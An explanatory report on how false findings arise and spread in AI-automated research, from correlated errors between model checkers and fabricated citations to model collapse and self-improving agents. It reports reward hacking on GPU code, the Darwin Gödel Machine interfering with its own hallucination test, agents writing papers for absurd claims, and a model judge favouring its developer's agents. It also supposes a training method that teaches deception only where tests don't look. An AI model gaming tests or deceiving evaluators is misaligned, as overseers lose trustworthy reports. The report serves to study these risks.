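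### When the same model writes and checks

A fresh context keeps a critic from being influenced by the first agent's reasoning, but copies of one model still have the same training. If that training taught the model that a flawed method is standard practice, the critic will probably approve the method.

In an earlier example, a second checker raised the share of accepted answers that were correct from 77% to 97%, but only because its mistakes were independent of the first checker's. The table shows what happens when their mistakes are correlated.

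| Wrong answers passed by the first checker that the second also passes | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 97% |
| 30% | 92% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 100% | 77% |

A second checker that repeats four-fifths of the first one's mistakes adds very little, and a third copy would probably add even less. Tests that an agent writes for itself have the same weakness. For example, Claude Fable 5's program for finding missing runs used the same incomplete schedule as the experiment.

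There is less evidence about how strongly the mistakes of real models overlap. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research in which a reviewer using a different model from the one that did the work found errors that a reviewer using the same model missed, though the reviewer's ability mattered as much as its independence. When they compared two judges themselves, Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra, especially towards Anthropic's agents. The share of criteria it failed was 8.6 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra's for Anthropic's agents, 2.2 points lower for OpenAI's and 3.8 points lower for open-weight ones. The comparison covered only 30 papers, so the extra leniency towards Anthropic's agents could be chance.

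Model judges have other weaknesses. Ding and colleagues cite a test in which the judges were right less than 55% of the time and did worst at verifying evidence. Model judges can still be useful, as the coordinating agents in the shadow evaluations showed, but these weaknesses are a reason to combine a model with a check that works differently instead of adding more copies of the model.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested two methods, a claim-to-evidence checker and Claude, on 129 numbers that they had not used to tune either one. For each method, 89% of the numbers it accepted were traceable. Among the 52 numbers that both methods accepted, 51 were traceable. A laboratory that wanted that level of reliability would still need a person to check the other 77.

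## Whether undetected errors build up or get weeded out

Some false results pass every check. The damage such a result does depends on whether later work exposes it or builds on it.

Suppose the false 84% from the overnight experiment goes unnoticed. The laboratory adopts the useless change to its training recipe and publishes a paper about it. Agents at other laboratories find the paper and use the new recipe in their own experiments. Their papers cite the first one, and the next language models train on all of these papers. A year later, a model recommends the change as standard practice, and a critic running on the same model approves it.

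Alternatively, the laboratory tries the change in its next model, and accuracy doesn't rise as expected. An engineer repeats the original experiment, gets 81% and drops the change.

Some undetected errors can build up while others get weeded out, so the overall effect depends on how quickly false findings disappear compared with how quickly new ones arrive. Suppose each generation of models adds 100 findings, five of them false, and the laboratory then drops a fixed share of its remaining false findings with each later generation.

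| False findings dropped per generation | Number left after 20 generations | Share of all findings | Share if research output doubles every generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 44 | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 10 | 0.5% | 3.4% |

If output stays steady, discarding half of the false findings each generation almost eliminates them. This helps much less if output doubles every generation, because most findings are then too new for anyone to have tested them in practice.

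False findings can also lead to more false findings. If each leads to 0.2 others per generation on average and the laboratory drops only 10% of them each generation, their number grows by 10% a generation even if agents stop hallucinating. If the laboratory drops 50% and agents keep hallucinating, the number levels off at about 17. Nobody has measured these rates for AI research, but there is evidence on how false material enters the literature and how well selection removes it.

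### Invented references in published papers

Invented references are the easiest false statements to count, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were invented. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

AI researchers have the same problem at their own conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1%, contained fabricated citations. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with such citations at three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, half of them at EMNLP 2025, the most recent. At SIGCSE, a conference on computing education, *Testing Our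 Foundations* (2026) found three invented references in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

Once published, invented references tend to go uncorrected. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI creating a research crisis in biomedicine?"; 林, 2026), Maxim Topaz of Columbia University discusses an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. Invented references rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, and publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. Topaz started the project after an AI chatbot added a false reference to a commentary Topaz was writing. Topaz had checked the references and missed it, but a journal editor noticed.

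These counts are approximate. Topaz's system was 91% accurate, and automated tools can miss whole papers. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found 13 fabricated references in 50 surveys of AI research. An earlier version of the audit had missed nine of them because it extracted no citations from the papers they were in. All 13 came from just four papers, so a few careless teams may account for much of the total.

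An invented reference doesn't make a paper's experiments wrong, as the NeurIPS organisers pointed out in January 2026. It mainly shows that nobody checked that part of the text. Invented results are more serious, and some papers contain signs of them. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to the ICLR 2027 conference with apparent placeholders or missing results, and more than ten similar papers on arXiv. One arXiv abstract reports success rates of 100% and 90.6% at proving theorems, but the caption of the supporting table reads "Planning scenario, not measured results". An agent that read only the abstract would treat the figures as findings. Shah doesn't establish that AI wrote any of these papers or that anyone meant to mislead.

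Conferences and archives have responded with penalties. The ICLR organisers announced in November 2025 that they would reject without review papers that contain invented references. *PseudoBench* (2026), a study of AI agents and pseudoscience, notes that arXiv has introduced stricter submission rules and posting bans.

These measures, or better models, may be reducing the number of hallucinated references. A November headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that they "may be a thing of the past". A headline is weak evidence, but a decline is plausible because a program can look up every title in a reference list. Such a check would not catch a false result in a paper whose references are all real.

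### Agents that accept a false premise

A false finding spreads further if the agents that read it don't question it. *PseudoBench* tested an extreme case of this by giving seven research agents 200 absurd claims, such as designs for perpetual motion machines, with supposed evidence for each. It instructed the agents to do a full research project in support of each claim and write it up as a paper.

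The agents finished in an average of 3.5 to 14 minutes, depending on the system, and none openly refused more than 4% of the tasks. The best agent scored 27.4% for resistance, which is 100 minus the average of three marks for how polished the paper is, how closely it follows the claim and how persuasive it is. The score is therefore not the share of claims the agent resisted. A well-written paper that completely rejected the claim might get 90, 0 and 0, for a resistance of 70%. Scores below 28% therefore mean that the agents mostly did as they were told.

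An agent may follow such instructions without believing the false claims. The researchers therefore repeated the test with neutral instructions on one agent, OpenAI's Codex. Codex then rejected or substantially corrected 48.5% of the claims, up from 7%, but still wrote papers supporting the other 51.5%.

The agents were more likely to preserve claims about physics, engineering and earth science than claims about mysticism or mathematics. The researchers suggest that the agents could check mathematical claims by calculation but had no quick way to refute physics claims, which came with familiar formulas. A false claim about a training recipe is also hard to refute quickly, and it is far more believable than a claim of perpetual motion. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have replaced, so current agents may do better. But an agent in a laboratory that receives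 the false 84% as background has less reason to doubt it than these agents had to doubt the claims they were given.

### Training on AI-generated text

False output can also reach later models through their training data. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models deteriorated when each generation trained on text from the one before, an effect called model collapse. Rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 texts a model produces, and the next model trains on 1,000 of those texts chosen at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the next model can't learn it or pass it on.

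But developers don't normally discard all their human-written text. Shumailov and colleagues found that keeping a tenth of the original data greatly reduced the damage. Also in 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that models avoided collapse if each generation's output was added to the existing data instead of replacing it.

A simple case shows why. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a sample and then generates the next sample around its estimate. Each new sample adds one unit of random squared error. If it replaces the old data, the errors add up to *n* units after *n* generations. If it joins the old data, the sample from generation *i* is only 1/*i* of the total, so it adds just 1/*i*² units:

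total error = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is therefore 100 units with replacement but less than two with accumulation.

The calculation covers random errors, which partly cancel out, but not a mistake that every generation repeats. If 1% of the reports on a recipe give its accuracy as 84% and the rest correctly give 81%, the average is 0.03 percentage points too high, however many reports there are. Dohmatob and colleagues found a related problem in a 2024 analysis, in which making even 1% of the training data synthetic could stop a model from improving as its training set grew.

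Checking training data helps more than simply adding to it. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?", 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) describes R-Zero, in which one copy of a model sets problems and another solves them. R-Zero raised a small model's average mathematics score by 6.49 points. But it used the model's own answers as the answer key, and after several rounds the key became less accurate and performance fell. Training on problems whose answers a program can verify avoids this fault. Patel and Han found that filtering and AI-generated text produced much of the recent improvement in training data.

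### Systems that keep what scores better

Some research systems test every change and build on those that work. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code and runs each new version on programming tasks. The Gödel machine, the older idea it is named after, would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The newer system uses tests because such proofs are almost never possible.

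According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on the programming test SWE-bench from 20% to 50%. When the version that proposed the changes stayed the same, the score reached only 39%, so the agent seems to have become better at improving itself. Its developers also found that the improvements worked with other language models. The system keeps an archive of working versions, including some that scored lower after a change, because a weaker version can have a stronger descendant.

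The developers also reported false gains. When they gave the Darwin Gödel Machine the goal of hallucinating less, it sometimes interfered with the test instead.

The startup Weco put more effort into preventing false gains in AIDE², the system described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). One agent rewrites another's code, and the rewritten agent then works on a set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget. It can see a public score while it works, but a private score on separate data determines whether the rewrite is kept. A rewrite therefore can't win by using a bigger budget, and the agent can't directly optimise the private score.

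The system ran for eight days without human help and accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. The agent's private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. One of these tested weather forecasting, which none of the selection tasks covered.

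The researchers also measured reward hacking on GPU code by checking whether a speed-up in an isolated test survived when they put the code into a real training program. The original agent reward hacked in 55% of 38 test cases, the final agent in 32%, and the engineers' agent in 39%. Selection had reduced reward hacking even though it wasn't designed to, although the sample is small.

The test's setup makes a large difference. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a talk by Weco's chief executive about an agent working on a fraud-detection task. With a loosely designed interface, test data leaked into the agent's work in 13 ways across 18 runs. A stricter interface eliminated the reward hacking.

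AIDE² gives weaker evidence that improvements compound. Srikanth and colleagues put an improved agent in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the engineers' agent. After three runs each, the average scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent seemed to reach a similar score in half as many steps, but the researchers consider the result inconclusive. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) ("How is AI learning to improve itself step by step?") likewise found insufficient public evidence that an improved system is better at making the next improvement.

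### Errors that selection leaves in place

A system that always keeps the best score will sometimes keep a lucky one. Suppose none of the 99 rewrites had any effect and the scores differed only by chance. The second score would have a one in two chance of being the highest so far, the third a one in three chance, and so on. The expected number of accepted rewrites would be:

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

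AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in its main run, two in another run, and four in a third, so these counts alone are weak evidence of progress. The results on the four outside benchmarks are much better evidence, because a lucky score during selection would not carry over to them.

A lucky score can also block later improvements. If a useless rewrite scores 0.76 when its true level is 0.72, the system will usually reject a later rewrite whose true level is 0.74. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one falsely accepted rewrite can disrupt the rest of the search. Periodically retesting the current best version would reduce this risk, but each test costs money.

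Selection doesn't remove harmless changes, either. The final AIDE² agent has a rule meant to stop it from choosing solutions that scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed the rule on the benchmark runs, they found it had never changed the agent's choice. The rule survived because it didn't lower the score. The researchers can't tell which of the agent's other parts matter.

The same thing can happen when a company builds a new model. Suppose it adds 20 changes to its training recipe. Ten raise the score by half a point each, while the other ten are useless and each add 1% to the cost of training. The new model scores five points higher, so the company keeps all 20 changes and pays about 10% more than it needs to.

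To find the useless changes, the company would have to remove each change in turn and compare the scores. If identical runs vary as much as in the overnight experiment, detecting an effect of half a point takes about 160 runs with the change and 160 without it. That may be affordable for a tiny model but not for a large one. Better scores therefore show that false findings haven't cancelled the company's gains, but not that the company has got rid of the false findings. Large errors are much easier to find, since one or two runs would usually reveal a change that lowered the score by ten points.

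### Research without a reliable score

Selection works best when an accurate score is easy to get. The score can be imperfect, but a better score must usually mean better work. Mathematics, programming and the first stage of training a language model often meet this condition.

When a model supplies the score, the score may become less reliable. 虎嗅网 describes Meta-Rewarding, a system in which a model also evaluated its own judgements and gradually became biased towards high scores. Der Spiegel (2026) reports a researcher's view that a self-improvement loop may stop after the first round if AI cannot assess whether its own results are good.

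Much AI safety research has this problem. Suppose two training methods equally reduce the number of lies a model tells on a test, but one makes the model more honest, while the other teaches it to lie only in situations the test doesn't cover. Selecting by test score can't separate them. If the second method is easier to find, an automated search will probably find it first.

Rare failures are also hard to measure. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks and a new method halves that rate. A test with 10,000 tasks would produce an average of 0.1 failures without the method and 0.05 with it, so there would usually be none either way. A company could run a million tasks, but not safely if the failure would cause a real-world disaster. A false finding about safety can therefore go uncorrected for years without affecting any measured result.

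Researchers can still automate the parts of safety work that have usable scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten kinds of failure to reduce, including deception and reward hacking. The agents proposed training methods and data, and the best methods significantly reduced the failures while preserving the models' general abilities. The models also improved on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for. One of the failures was hallucination, which Anthropic defines in this study as making claims that a provided source doesn't support. Automated research might therefore help reduce one of the faults that make it unreliable.

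Chen and colleagues used small models and chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. In the earlier experiment on weak models supervising stronger ones, Anthropic worked hard to keep the agents from gaming the tests and scored them on separate test data, but the result still didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Good tests can therefore make automated safety research useful, but they don't guarantee that its results will apply to production-scale models, which matter most.

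Capability research could therefore speed up more than safety research, even if agents make the same number of mistakes in both. A false claim about capability often leads to a disappointing score, but a false claim that a model is safe may lead a company to release the model, after which the company has less reason to investigate. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to assess risks and to develop and test protections against them.

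AISI is also concerned that as AI systems do more of the work, each generation will shape the next more strongly. In principle, one system could eventually develop its successor with little or no human involvement. If that system wrote both the training data and the safety tests, the same mistaken assumption could appear in both, and the successor would pass the tests.
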